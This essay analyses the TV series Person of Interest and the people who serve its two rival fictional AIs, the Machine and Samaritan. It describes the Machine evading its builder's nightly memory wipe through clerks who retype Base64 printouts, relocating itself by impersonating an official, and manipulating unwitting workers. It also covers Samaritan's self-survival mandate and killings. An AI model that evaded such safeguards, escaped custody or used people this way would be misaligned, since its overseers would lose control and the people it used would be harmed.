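# Human operatives of the two rival AIs in Person of Interest

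## The series, its two AIs and why they need people

*Person of Interest* is an American science fiction crime drama that ran on CBS for five seasons and 103 episodes, from September 22, 2011 to June 21, 2016. Jonathan Nolan created it and ran it with Greg Plageman. In the series, the US government secretly acquires an artificial intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The AI, which its builder calls the Machine, monitors email, phone calls and surveillance cameras to find terrorists before they strike. In the later seasons a second AI, Samaritan, hunts the Machine, and the two fight a war that almost nobody else knows about. They fight mostly through people, some of whom never learn whom they are working for.

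The Machine detects far more than terrorism. In the pilot, its builder, Harold Finch, explains that he had to teach it to divide what it saw into two lists. Relevant threats, those that could kill on a large scale, go to the NSA or the FBI. Irrelevant ones are ordinary violent crimes, which the Machine erases every night at midnight. Finch acts on the second list through a back door, which gives him only the Social Security number of someone about to be involved in violence, as victim or perpetrator. "Nine digits, that's all we get," he says in the transcript on the fan-run Person of Interest Wiki (*Episode 1x01 “Pilot”*). Finch can't tell from the number which role the person will play. In the first case, he and his new employee spend most of the episode protecting a prosecutor, Diane Hansen, before discovering that she is arranging the murders.

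Seven characters matter most for what follows:

- Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, built the Machine and tries to save the people on its irrelevant list.
- John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA operative whom the government thinks dead, does the physical work for Finch.
- Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) killed people on relevant numbers for the government, without knowing where the numbers came from, until her employers turned on her.
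- Root (Amy Acker), a hacker whose real name is Samantha Groves, reveres the Machine and becomes its "analog interface", the series' term for a person through whom an AI speaks and acts.
- Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a corrupt New York detective whom Reese forces to help.
- John Greer (John Nolan), once an officer of the British intelligence service MI6, runs Decima Technologies, the private intelligence company that serves Samaritan.
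- Control (Camryn Manheim), who has no other name, heads the government side of Northern Lights, the secret programme whose agents, from the series' version of a real US Army unit, the Intelligence Support Activity (ISA), kill or capture the people on the relevant list.

The war between the two AIs begins only at the end of season 3. In season 1 (2011–12), Finch and Reese handle a new number most weeks, and the Machine does little more than supply it. Season 2 (2012–13) introduces Shaw and Decima, whose computer virus forces the Machine to restart. The restart frees the Machine from outside control, and it moves itself to a location that even Finch does not know. In season 3 (2013–14), it directs people itself, chiefly Root, while Decima rebuilds Samaritan from stolen backups. Samaritan gains the government's surveillance feeds in the finale, "Deus Ex Machina" (May 13, 2014), and Finch's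 team scatters and takes on false identities. The team stays in hiding in season 4 (2014–15), which ends with the Machine compressed into a briefcase while Samaritan kills or abducts people it regards as obstacles. In season 5 (2016), which has only 13 episodes, the team rebuilds the Machine, and a virus finally destroys both Samaritan and the original Machine. Root and Reese die, but a copy of the Machine survives and telephones Shaw.

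The producers chose never to drop the weekly case entirely. Nolan told World Screen's *Exclusive Interview* that much of the audience had no time to watch every week, and that *The X-Files* was his benchmark for telling a complete story in an hour while moving a larger one forward. One result is that the series has many minor characters who meet an AI for an episode or two, do something for it and leave.

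### A closed system and an open one

The Machine is a closed system. It gives out a number, and nobody can question it. Nolan admitted in Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* (October 2013) that this was convenient for the plot, but he also had a political reason. He and his writers had studied Total Information Awareness, Admiral John Poindexter's surveillance project, and asked how to build such a system so that its owners could not use it against their political rivals. A black box that took in everything and returned only the answer seemed the simplest solution. Nolan compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that software reads their mail because no human does.

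Finch also limited what the Machine could become. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, he allowed no remote access to its code, and he made it delete its own memory every midnight and rebuild itself 1.618 seconds later from its core code and the relevant numbers. This goes well beyond the erasure of a list that he describes in the pilot. His partner Nathan Ingram thought it cruel, since memories make people who they are. Finch answered that letting the Machine grow past its programming was an existential risk. (Ingram, in the later telling, also built the back door for which Finch takes credit in the pilot.)

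The third safeguard was moral teaching. Finch built 43 versions of the Machine, and only one learned to care about people. The others tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions. He taught the surviving version chess and then, in a flashback in "If-Then-Else" (season 4, January 6, 2015), warned it not to treat people like chess pieces, with some worth more than others. The lesson was practical because the Machine would later send people into gunfire.

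Arthur Claypool, who had studied with Finch at MIT, developed Samaritan for the NSA. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, he repeatedly deleted pieces of its code and let evolutionary algorithms repair the damage. After about 360,000 iterations, it ran for 30 seconds in February 2005. Claypool had selected for survival, whereas Finch had kept the version of the Machine that cared. The government then closed the project, but Claypool secretly saved backups, which Decima later stole.

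Samaritan is also an open system, so its users can ask it about anyone. In its trial run in April 2014, Greer obtains access to the NSA's New York feeds for 24 hours and orders it to find Finch. After four hours, it has located several dozen terrorists but is still looking for Finch. The episodes show no midnight purge of its memory, and in "Honor Among Thieves" (season 4, November 2014) it reconstructs deleted surveillance footage. Its standing orders, or mandates, are to eliminate threats to US national security and to its own survival, and it interprets both loosely.

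The two AIs argue about all this in "The Cold War" (season 4, December 16, 2014), where they talk directly for the first time, the Machine through Root and Samaritan through a boy named Gabriel. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, the Machine tells Samaritan, "I was built with something you were not. A moral code." Samaritan replies that it has seen that code waver. According to Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest*, the Machine wants to preserve free will and thinks the world should belong to humanity, while Samaritan considers free will an excuse for ideology and killing, and thinks people need a firm hand.

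The contrast in design weakens towards the end of the series. When Finch rebuilds the Machine in season 5, he makes it an open system that keeps its memories, and he closes it again only later. Nolan had already asked in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015) whether it would be the same Machine when someone switched it back on. At first it is not. In "SNAFU" (season 5, May 2016), the restored Machine has lost its sense of time and experiences everything its friends have ever done as happening today, so it classes them as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by showing it the people the team has saved. Its moral code needed memories to work on, so the nightly wipe looks like a worse idea than Finch had thought.

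### What the AIs call the people they watch

Much of the series looks as if it is playing on the AIs' own screens, with a box or caption around each face. The Machine's boxes are colour-coded, and the Person of Interest Wiki explains the code.

| The Machine's box | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| White | Anyone under observation who poses no threat |
| White with red corners | A possible perpetrator of ordinary violence |
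| Red | A relevant threat, or a threat to the Machine, to Finch or to its assets |
| Yellow | Someone who knows that the Machine exists |
| Black with yellow corners | The analog interface, Root |
| Blue | A government agent who acts on relevant numbers |

IMDb gives much the same key, except that it reserves the red corners for violence that is imminent or under way. The yellow box marks people who know about the Machine. People who work for it unknowingly usually keep the same white box as any passer-by, and government agents have blue boxes whether or not they know where their orders come from, so colour alone does not identify everyone who works for the Machine.

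Samaritan classifies people by their usefulness and conformity. Threats work against its mandates, deviants depart from social norms, and most other people are irrelevant. It calls the people who work for it assets, a term the Machine also uses for its own people. Samaritan may display a card showing an asset's function, Social Security number and mandate, or assigned task. Many assets also have a number. For example, Greer's lieutenant Jeremy Lambert is Asset 401, and the assassin Martine Rousseau is Asset 029. The Machine's captions for its inner circle are closer to job titles, with Finch labeled "Admin" and Reese "Primary Asset".

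### What a networked AI cannot do for itself

Both AIs can do some things without people. The Machine can drive a computerised car, display text on a phone that has no network connection and alter the records that identify a visitor to a guarded building. In "Lady Killer" (season 3, October 8, 2013), it operates a drug dispenser at Root's request in the psychiatric hospital where she is a patient. Samaritan crashes the stock market and sends surges through the power grid. In "B.S.O.D." (season 5, May 3, 2016), it kills a police investigator through his pacemaker, and in the finale it launches a cruise missile from a warship.

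Neither AI has a body, and the series repeatedly shows why that matters. In the same hospital, Root tells her doctor that the Machine needs her because it has limits. The clearest case comes in ".exe" (season 5, June 14, 2016). Finch enters the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade to release the virus that will destroy Samaritan, and the building's shielding cuts off the Machine's signal. The Machine can't help him until Reese and Shaw walk in and attach a wireless modem to a cable. It then flashes Morse code on Finch's phone to give him the entry code for a locked door.

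People can also see what an AI has been made unable to see. Before Samaritan went live, Root's hackers altered seven of its servers so that it would ignore seven false identities. *Person of Interest: Deus Ex Machina Rewatch* (2025), a discussion thread on the site MetaFilter, says these identities belong to Finch, Reese, Shaw, Root and three of the hackers. Samaritan can watch these people pass a camera and class them as irrelevant. When Greer realises that Samaritan has a blind spot, he sends Rousseau and a team of agents to find them through old-fashioned detective work, asking questions and following leads.

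The other reason the AIs need people is secrecy. The Machine's government clients receive its warnings as entries in intelligence reports with no stated origin, and Finch believes that he would lose his access if anyone discovered it. Once Samaritan is running, the Machine has to limit its contact with Root, because constant communication could give them both away. Samaritan has more power but similar reasons to stay hidden. In "The Cold War", it tries to frighten the Machine into a meeting through what The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* described as escalating demonstrations of soft power. First, Reese goes to stop a woman from murdering her husband and finds a Samaritan agent already there, assuring her that the man has died of an accidental insulin overdose. Then, without revealing itself to the city, Samaritan gives New York a day without crime, followed by a day of chaos that it causes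 largely by making private information public.

The explanation has gaps. An AI that can stop a heart through a pacemaker could do without at least some of its assassins, and a cruise missile is not a discreet weapon. Some of the need for people surely comes from the screenwriters, since a drama needs human characters on screen. Samaritan gives a further reason in "The Cold War", that both AIs need humanity to generate the information they depend on, but this explains why they would keep humanity alive, not why Samaritan needs an operative like Lambert.

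### What the creators said they were doing

Nolan grew up in Britain in the 1970s, when cameras were going up in response to IRA bombings, and he told World Screen that even as a small boy he understood there were more cameras than people to watch them. In the series, the Machine does the watching that people could not. io9's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, an interview from May 2014, reported that executives originally pushed to avoid any mention of where the numbers came from. Nolan put it more mildly, saying that "someone asked us" whether the series ever had to explain them, and Plageman replied that viewers needed to understand that this was about AI.

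In the same interview, Nolan explained the reasoning behind the second AI. He distrusted the idea of a single Singularity, the moment at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, because life on Earth had developed into many competing forms. He expected a "pantheon" of competing AIs, "using us to fuck with each other". He also thought some roughly human-like intelligence would emerge within five to ten years, though seven months earlier he had told Smithsonian magazine that it was still a long way off. Between the two interviews, he and Plageman had been writing the Samaritan story. They also discussed the future of AI for the season 3 DVD with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who praised the series for exploring what happens when intelligent systems develop agency and come into conflict (Omohundro, 2014, *Person of Interest DVD*).

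By January 2015, the war between the two AIs was under way on screen. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Plageman explained that nobody knew whether a real AI would have a sense of morality, so they had created one that did and one that might not. Nolan nonetheless described both as "manipulating small teams of loyalist humans" in "a private war".

The rest of his phrase, "small teams of loyalist humans", fits the series less well. It describes Finch's circle and perhaps Greer's, but Samaritan has thousands of operatives around the world, and many of the people who help either AI have never heard of it, so they cannot be loyal to it. The last season also introduces a second team working for the Machine in Washington, and Plageman later suggested in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* (2016) that viewers could now imagine others elsewhere.

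Nolan also told io9 about a game he liked, "What if it already happened?" Warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were in the news, and in the series, the event they feared has already happened without anyone noticing. He thought this plausible because modern people no longer look for a hidden will behind the weather or the markets, and because they have heard so many conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real conspiracy. Critics later called the series prescient, though Nolan disclaimed any "gift for prophecy" in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's Person of Interest predicted AI*. If nobody in the story can tell that an AI has taken over, a character who gets an odd instruction or a generous job offer cannot easily tell who sent it.

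### Four questions about an operative

"Operative" can mean anyone who carries out tasks for either AI, and "unwitting operative" someone who does not know that the tasks come from an AI. Because the word covers both a devotee like Root and a stranger doing an errand, a useful description of an operative also needs to include who gives the task, what the person knows, why they obey, and whether they can refuse.

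The pilot already gives two quite different sets of answers. Reese gets his task from Finch, who passes on a number but at first won't say where it came from, and doesn't describe the Machine until halfway through the case. Reese agrees because a woman he loved died while he was too far away to help, and Finch offers him the chance to reach someone else in time. He refuses at first, calling Finch a bored rich man, hitting a bodyguard and leaving. He later wakes in an unfamiliar hotel room with one hand tied to the bed and hears what sounds like a woman being murdered next door. He breaks in and finds Finch beside a three-year-old recording, and Finch asks him again.

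Fusco, by contrast, is coerced. He is driving Reese to Oyster Bay to kill him when Reese tells Fusco he has a new employer, threatens to kill him if he hurts anybody, and sets off a grenade in the car. Fusco takes his tasks from Reese, at first out of fear, and knows nothing about an AI. More than three years later he still did not know, and Nolan told io9 he was not sure Fusco could "wrap his brain around it" if anyone explained.

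## Workers who serve the Machine without knowing it

Fusco at least knows he takes orders from Reese. Other characters who work for the Machine believe they have an ordinary employer or serve the US government. The series reveals them in season 2, a year before Samaritan goes online, so the AI it presents as humane is the first of the two to use people who don't know what they are working for.

### The clerks who typed the Machine's memories

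Finch erased the Machine's memory because, in its early days, it treated him as more important than anyone else. It altered its own code to look out for him, and in a flashback in "The Contingency" (season 2, September 27, 2012) it saves him from a distracted driver, who dies in the crash. Finch tells it that it should protect everyone. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Ernest Thornhill*, the Machine had imprinted on him as a child does on a parent, and he believed the world needed a machine to protect it, not a person. In 2006 he decided to wipe its memory every night so that it would never keep an attachment or a plan for longer than a day.

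In "Zero Day" (season 2, May 2, 2013), Finch finds out how the Machine got round this. It sends him the number of Ernest Thornhill, a chief executive who is buying up payphone companies and who, in the words of Apple TV's *Zero Day* (2013), is "so elusive no one has ever seen him". Thornhill doesn't exist. The Machine made his photograph by blending several faces, and his surname is that of the hero of Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*, whom foreign agents mistake for a spy who doesn't exist either. The scheme went like this:

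1. In November 2012, "Thornhill" opened a bank account with one penny in it. Within 24 hours it held $20 million.
2. The money paid for the payphone companies and for the Thornhill Corporation, a data-entry firm with an office full of clerks.
3. Every night before midnight, the Machine printed out its memories in Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols.
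4. At midnight it erased itself and restarted, as Finch had intended.
5. The next day, the clerks typed the pages back in.

A page of Base64 looks like gibberish, so a clerk could copy it perfectly and learn nothing.

Finch's safeguard erased the Machine's memory but not the paper stored in an office. One viewer asked how the restarted Machine knew there was anything to recover, since it could not have remembered its plan. Most likely it didn't need to know, because the clerks came to work each morning as usual and kept the plan going. They didn't need access to the Machine's hardware, which Finch had carefully closed off, because the Machine presumably read what they typed, as it read everyone else's computers. By the time Finch discovers the office, the Machine has a fortune, a staff and months of memories, although he meant it to start afresh each day.

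It is less clear what prompted the Machine to act. Mark Oshiro's *Mark Watches 'Person of Interest': S02E21* treats the office as its response to the Decima virus, which Reese's former CIA partner Kara Stanton releases in "Dead Reckoning" (January 31, 2013). The virus would force a hard reset, after which the Machine would ring a payphone and give whoever answered full access for 24 hours. That would explain its interest in payphones, but not quite why it needed to own them. But the wiki dates the bank account to two months before "Dead Reckoning" aired. If that date is right, the Machine was already evading its maker's limit before anybody attacked it, which is more worrying than self-defence.

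The scheme is also too slow to restore much data. A commenter on the site Doux Reviews calculated that retyping one terabyte in a day, at 300 keystrokes a minute, would take about two million typists working without a break. At that speed, a hundred clerks on eight-hour shifts could restore about 11 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a few phone photographs, so the Machine must have chosen a very small part of its memory to keep. Other viewers compared the printouts to the notes in the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and writes himself reminders.

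The clerks get their tasks from a chief executive who isn't real, and they know nothing about the AI behind him. They work for a wage. Presumably any of them could resign, and the Machine would hire someone else.

### The boxes on the utility poles

The season 4 finale, "YHWH" (May 5, 2015), opens with a lineman installing a box on a utility pole. At that point nobody on Finch's team knows where the Machine is. Two years earlier it had left the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, where the government kept it, by having itself moved out node by node over five weeks. According to Person of Interest Wiki, it confirmed the order by impersonating Special Counsel, the official who oversaw Northern Lights' field operations, evidently because someone at Hanford wanted confirmation.

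The Machine had moved into the electrical grid. A second company, Thornhill Utilities, installed and maintained the boxes that housed it across the country. The boxes looked like equipment for smoothing the power supply, and the Machine's signals travelled through unused capacity in the copper power lines.

The company forbids its staff to look inside the boxes, and one worker who looks disappears. The wiki doesn't explain what happened to this person, and its summary of the episode, *Episode 422*, leaves the incident out. The Machine may simply have fired the worker, though "disappears" is an odd word for that. Either way, the arrangement is harsher than the one at the data-entry office, where the clerks could stare at their pages all day without understanding them. A lineman could find out what he was installing by opening a lid, and the company punishes him for trying.

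The work is also more dangerous than it looks. Once Samaritan discovers where the Machine is hiding, it attacks the grid with surges and brownouts, starting on the West Coast. A lineman servicing a box that week would not have known his equipment was a target. One surge burns out the computers in the Brooklyn substation where Finch is trying to save the Machine, and knocks him off his feet.

The Machine keeps using the Thornhill name. It texts instructions to Harper Rose, a former number, under that name, and in the series finale, "return 0" (June 21, 2016), it uses the name to hire snipers. They rescue Reese and Fusco by killing three corrupt police officers, without knowing who is paying them.

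### Shaw, Cole and "Research"

Government agents had been in much the same position for years. "Relevance" (season 2, February 21, 2013) keeps Finch and Reese in the background and follows Sameen Shaw and Michael Cole, a two-person ISA team that kills terrorists before they can strike. Cole does the surveillance and hacking, and Shaw does the shooting. She had trained as a doctor but changed careers because, in her words, she "figured I was better at killing people than fixing them". According to the fan-written site TV Tropes, Control says the programme has prevented more than 800 attacks on American soil.

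Each killing begins with a Social Security number that the Machine has slipped into an FBI or NSA report. The few officials who know about the Machine, Control and Special Counsel among them, call the source "Research". The number then goes to a handler. Cole and Shaw get theirs from a man named Wilson. The two have heard that Research is a group at the Pentagon and, as Doux Reviews recounts, that its information comes from prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. Most other hit squads have not heard of Research.

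Nobody on this chain can ask the Machine what it meant by a number. Finch gave the government no plans or documentation and, according to TV Tropes, encrypted the operating system, so officials can only feed it data and wait. People decide whether to kill based on a number, and they are sometimes wrong. In "4C" (season 3, January 14, 2014), the Machine flags Owen Matthews because an assassin plans to crash a passenger plane to kill him. The ISA assumes Matthews is the threat because his testimony would embarrass the government. Finch comments that he built the Machine to prevent national tragedies, not national embarrassments. The Machine has to put Reese on the plane to stop the disaster.

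The agents can investigate the target. Control insists on this, either checking herself or sending her people, and many of them like to be sure before they shoot. Cole's superiors consider it a mistake that he keeps checking after the target is dead. He and Shaw had killed Daniel Aquino, an electrical engineer, as a terrorist, and Cole discovers that Aquino had worked for the US government. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Michael Cole*, Cole is convinced that Aquino was innocent and that the US government had framed him. Cole cannot tell a real warning from a name that an official has added, because both would reach him through Wilson.

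Cole raises his doubts with Wilson and makes clear that Shaw had nothing to do with them. Wilson sends a squad to kill them both, and Cole dies shielding her. Nothing physically stopped Cole from questioning an order, but the programme treated his question as a leak. Until then, he and Shaw had little reason to ask because Research was always right, though that accuracy eventually made Cole suspicious.

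The Machine does try to protect them. Although they have spent years killing people on its relevant list, it treats them as irrelevant cases and sends their numbers to Finch through the back door. Reese tries to help Shaw, but she mistakes him for another assassin and shoots him. After he rescues her from a second squad, Finch tells her that Research doesn't exist. She turns down his help, delivers Cole's evidence to Special Counsel and shoots Wilson in front of him. Special Counsel lets her leave, but his assassin, Hersh, injects her with poison on a crowded street. Finch's team fakes her death and revives her.

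Shaw's anger is about Cole. She tells Special Counsel that she understands why the programme matters, and doesn't complain that it kept the source of the numbers from her. A commenter on Doux Reviews suspected that she was just telling him what he wanted to hear, which is possible, since she needed to leave the room alive. (She later becomes a prisoner of Samaritan, which does try to change her mind.)

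The series gives little reason to think that people who know about the Machine use it better than those who don't. The officials who know the most order Cole's death. In 2010, when Finch's partner Nathan Ingram is about to tell the press about the Machine, they let a suicide bomber attack the ferry terminal where Ingram is meeting Finch. A flashback in "God Mode" (season 2, May 9, 2013) shows Hersh manipulating the man into setting off the bomb, which kills Ingram and many others. In ".exe", the Machine shows Finch a simulation of a world in which he never built it. Cole is alive there, still working with Shaw, and still asking why she didn't hear a target out before she killed him. The Machine is hardly a neutral source on life without it, but the scene fits "Relevance", in which Cole's doubts come from looking closely at the people he helps to kill.

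### Whether the clerks have a complaint

The programme plainly wronged Cole and Shaw by hiding facts they needed to decide whom to kill. It is harder to say whether the typists were wronged, because they agreed to do data entry for money and the job was what they had agreed to. Many real clerks don't know what their employer does with the forms they process, and people don't generally consider them victims for that reason alone.

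The clerks did not know that they were undoing a limit the Machine's builder considered necessary for the safety of humanity. Some might have been glad to help a mind that lost its memories every night, and others would surely have quit, but none of them got to choose. They were also in more danger than most data-entry clerks, because Decima was hunting Thornhill and his company was an obvious place to look.

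The best defence of the Machine's secrecy is that the clerks would have been in even more danger if they had known. Northern Lights kills people who learn about the Machine, as Cole's case shows, so a clerk who understood the printouts might not have lived long. That was a good reason to keep the clerks uninformed once they were hired, but a much weaker reason to hire them, since the Machine created the need for secrecy along with the job. The clerks were probably wronged, if mildly by the standards of this series, even if none of them came to harm. Finch had taught the Machine not to treat people as chess pieces, and although it didn't sacrifice the clerks, it used them without asking.

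"Zero Day" focuses more on the wrong done to the Machine. Root accuses Finch of murdering it every night, and many viewers agreed with her. Oshiro calls complicity the season's theme and applies it to Fusco, Reese and Finch, but not to the typists. The commenters on Doux Reviews calculated how many typists the scheme would need but didn't ask whether anyone owed them an explanation. The series gives more attention to an unwitting employee in season 5, when Samaritan hires Jeff Blackwell.

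The show does address what people owe Cole. After his death, the government passes him off as a member of a militant group. In "Trojan Horse" (season 2, April 4, 2013), Shaw wants to tell his parents the truth, but knowing it would put them in danger. Finch instead hacks the CIA's records, adds a file that lists Cole as an agent who died undercover, and leaks it to the press. His parents can now be proud of him, though they still don't know whom he worked for or why he died.

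## Root and the others who follow the Machine by choice

Cole died without learning what he had worked for. Root knew about the Machine long before it spoke to her, and she killed several people while looking for it. Most of the others who knowingly served the Machine had been numbers themselves, and it sought them out.

### From contract killer to convert

Samantha Groves grew up in Bishop, Texas. In 1991, she saw her friend Hanna Frey get into a local man's car, and Hanna never came home. The librarian, who was in love with the man, bullied Samantha into keeping quiet. Two years later, when Samantha was about 14, she stole $100,000 from a drug lord's bank account and framed the man for the theft so that the drug lord would have him killed, according to Person of Interest Wiki.

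She later took the name Root, after the account that can change anything on a Unix computer, and worked as a hacker and contract killer. Before she ever communicated with an AI, she was already good at getting people to do things without telling them why. In "Root Cause" (season 1, February 2, 2012), she has a congressman murdered and leaves an unemployed man to take the blame. In "Firewall" (season 1, May 17, 2012), she poses as a psychotherapist, anonymously arranges for corrupt police officers to kill her, and hires a con man to play a threatening patient, all so that the Machine will send Finch her number. The officers and the con man are effectively her unwitting operatives.

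The trick works, and she takes Finch hostage. He assumes that she wants to control the Machine, but she wants to set it free. People do stupid and selfish things, she tells him, because nobody designed them. "We're just an accident, Harold. We're just bad code." The Machine is rational and perfect because somebody did design it. (That somebody was Finch, who must be bad code himself if she is right about people.)

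When Decima's virus forces the Machine to restart, Root answers the payphone call that gives her 24 hours of full access. Finch secretly splits the line so that Reese gets the same access. According to MetaFilter's recap of "God Mode", the Machine tells each of them where enemies are by clock position. Root asks for tones instead of words and shoots two Decima men through a door. She also orders the Machine to find glasses for Finch, who has lost his, and it directs her to a stranger with the same prescription. Reese wants to find Finch, but the Machine keeps sending him to rescue other people on the way, including a couple whose wedding a jilted man is about to interrupt with a gun.

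Root's access to the Machine expires as she reaches the vault where the government kept it. "C'mon Harold, time to meet God," she says, in a line quoted by Doux Reviews, but the vault is empty. She is about to shoot Finch when Shaw shoots her in the shoulder. Days later, a payphone rings in the psychiatric hospital where Finch and Reese have left her. The Machine asks whether she can hear it, and she says, "Absolutely." From this call onwards, the Machine gives the orders and she has no power over it.

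It is not obvious why the Machine wants her. In "Liberty" (season 3, September 24, 2013), it calculates what might follow from its involvement with her. The possible outcomes include her capture or death. If she carries out a murder she has threatened, there is a 12% chance of events that end in Finch's death. The Machine rates global thermonuclear war as more likely than Root having a child. The probability of successfully "retasking" her is unknown. An essay on the site TV Obsessive suggests that the Machine probably wanted some mix of improving her, having a fanatical helper who would do what the others wouldn't, and connecting with a human being. Root tells her doctor that she doesn't know why the Machine chose her and that she is scared.

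The Machine starts by stopping Root from killing people. She tells her doctor that he is hearing her half of an argument with the Machine about whether she will kill him. When Control's assassin, Hersh, comes for her, she shoots him and considers killing him, but the Machine tells her not to, and she leaves. At this stage she still thinks people are bad code, and she spares them because the Machine has told her to.

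### Speaking for the Machine

As analog interface, Root is the only person who can hold a conversation with the Machine. The Machine calls the relevant numbers its primary operations and the irrelevant ones its secondary operations. Root handles the tertiary operations, which concern people the Machine classes as "necessary" rather than relevant or irrelevant, though it doesn't tell her what they are necessary for.

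Finch doesn't trust any of this and locks Root in a room in the library he uses as his headquarters. She tells him not to be jealous that the Machine talks to her, because "Mom still loves us both". He asks whether she has considered that the Machine might want her locked up, a hard question for someone who believes that everything it arranges is for the best. In "The Devil's Share" (season 3, November 26, 2013), he lets her out to help find Reese, and afterwards she chooses to stay in the library.

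In "Aletheia" (season 3, January 7, 2014), Root rescues Finch and Shaw from Control's men, but she is shot in the arm and captured. Control, who wants access to the Machine, injects her alternately with a barbiturate to knock her out and an amphetamine to wake her. When Root admits to being the Machine's interface, Control cuts a bone out of her right ear without anaesthetic, leaving her deaf in that ear. Meanwhile, the Machine uses a phone that Control has put on the table to send Root Morse code at about 14,200 hertz, too high for someone of Control's age to hear. According to a decoding on MetaFilter, the message begins with "SORRY", then lists Control's signs of fear and the history of a badly repaired knee belonging to someone at two o'clock, presumably a guard.

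Root steals Control's knife, holds it to her head and speaks for the Machine. When Control says that the Machine belongs to her, it replies through Root that Control belongs to it. It says that it guards her and is always watching, and that she must not question its judgements or pursue its agents. Root says the Machine wants to save Control. Control asks from what, but Root only giggles and asks, "Isn't she the best?"

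Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* leaves open whether the Machine declined to answer or Root censored it, and questions how much of the speech was Root's own interpretation. Root calls the Machine "she", for instance, though it had never called itself that. Control can't tell either, because she hears from the Machine only through Root, who adores it.

In Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's producers tell us what the Machine really is*, Nolan compared the Machine to the CIA, which in 1959 had one group plotting to kill Fidel Castro and another down the hallway courting him. He said such a mind could be "authentically itself" while having a different relationship with everyone it dealt with. The Machine kept the distance Finch had wanted, but it had a different relationship with Root. The Machine that threatened Control was therefore Root's version, but Nolan thought the existence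 of "different machines in the Machine" did not make her words any less genuine. This fits "God Mode", where two people with the same access had such different days. It also means that Root can't learn much about the Machine by comparing her experience with Finch's, because each could be accurately describing a different relationship.

### One instruction at a time

"Root Path" (season 3, March 2014), shown on screen as "/", follows Root through a series of errands. She once told Shaw that she usually learns what to do a second before she has to do it, adding, "The big picture, that's Hers." Christian Gamers Guild's *Faith in Play #34* (2020) quotes that line with approval.

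Root's first errand is to stop a prison transport in Illinois and take a car thief named Billy Parsons off it. Billy, who knows even less about the plan than she does, looks like Gunter Schmitz, a computer scientist who works for the Defense Department. Root cleans him up, gives him Schmitz's identity and uses him to get hold of a package meant for Schmitz. Then she leaves him for the police, but gives him a tip that will make prison easier. Gizmodo's *The Machine is on the warpath, on Person of Interest* describes her usual method as grabbing someone, using them and then doing them a favour.

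The Machine then sends her to New York to meet Cyrus Wells, a janitor. He goes with her happily because he believes there is a plan and she is part of it. Finch has received Cyrus's number at the same time and suspects that Root is the danger. When he asks what she knows about Cyrus, she answers scornfully that he is a janitor with some ideas about determinism and that she thinks he likes Doris Day. She says the Machine would have told her more if it wanted her to know.

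The errands turn out to be connected. Billy's package contained the specifications of a new processor, the only one fast enough to run Samaritan. The NSA keeps the processor at a front company called Maxwell, on a floor that Cyrus cleans. Decima needs Cyrus to get it because his eye opens the retinal scanner.

The Machine benefits from giving Root instructions one step at a time. It can change the plan after any step without explaining the change, and because Root doesn't know the full plan, she can't argue with it or reveal it under torture. According to The A.V. Club, Root likes working without context or explanation because it suits her view of the universe as absurd.

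The disadvantages of relying on the Machine's instructions appear when Decima's men ambush Root and Cyrus in a park. They jam her earpiece, which cuts off the instructions, and take Cyrus. Viewers commenting on Doux Reviews already thought she relied on the Machine too much, and one worried that Samaritan might someday break into her feed and give her false directions. This is a serious weakness because someone who is never told what an order is for can't use its purpose to spot a forgery.

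Root makes her connection to the Machine harder to break by getting a cochlear implant, an electronic device that lets a deaf ear hear. Finch redesigns part of it, and Root blackmails a doctor into putting it in the ear that Control ruined. Decima can't jam the implant, and Root can't take it out as she could an earpiece.

Cyrus used to run a rich investment firm with two college friends. In April 2009, an assassin sent by Root killed both friends at their office and put Cyrus in intensive care for ten weeks. The Machine didn't mention this to Root, who works it out after seeing an old photograph in his apartment. Fighting back tears, she asks Finch "How badly did you have to break it" to make it care so much about people. Finch replies that caring is what made it work.

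Mark Oshiro, in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S03E17* (2017), considers the Machine the real moral agent here. In his reading, it put Root in front of a man whose life she had nearly ruined so that she would learn remorse, and it sent his number to Finch's team in case she didn't. That is plausible, but Decima wanted Cyrus's eye regardless of what Root had done to him in 2009, so the Machine needed somebody there anyway. If it did intend a lesson, it used Cyrus's grief to teach her without asking him. Cyrus never finds out, because Root doesn't tell him.

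Root must finally choose between protecting the processor and rescuing Cyrus. She rescues him with Reese and Fusco, and Decima gets away with the processor. She probably did as the Machine asked, since she had complained to Finch that it kept telling her to save Cyrus, though one commenter on Doux Reviews thought she had disobeyed it. But this time she knew why saving him mattered, and she had her own reason to want it.

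When the government shuts down Northern Lights in "Most Likely To..." (season 3, April 2014), the Machine also gives Root the relevant numbers, which had kept whole squads of ISA agents busy. Soon afterwards, she collects Shaw from a bar and tells her they are going to steal a plane and fly to Alaska. In season 4, the others each live under one false identity that hides them from Samaritan, while the Machine gives Root a new one every few days, so she can move around freely but has nowhere to call home.

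### The hackers and the Washington team

Several of the "necessary" people later become Root's helpers. The first is Jason Greenfield, a hacker and former member of Vigilance, a violent group opposed to government surveillance. He left when the group murdered a man he had only wanted to frighten. He offered the government what he knew in exchange for a new identity, but the CIA faked his death and put him in a secret prison. In "Mors Praematura" (season 3, October 29, 2013), Root gets herself taken there, frees him when Vigilance attacks the truck moving the prisoners, and gives him money and travel documents. She tells him she is following orders. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *Jason Greenfield*, he settles in Cartagena, Colombia.

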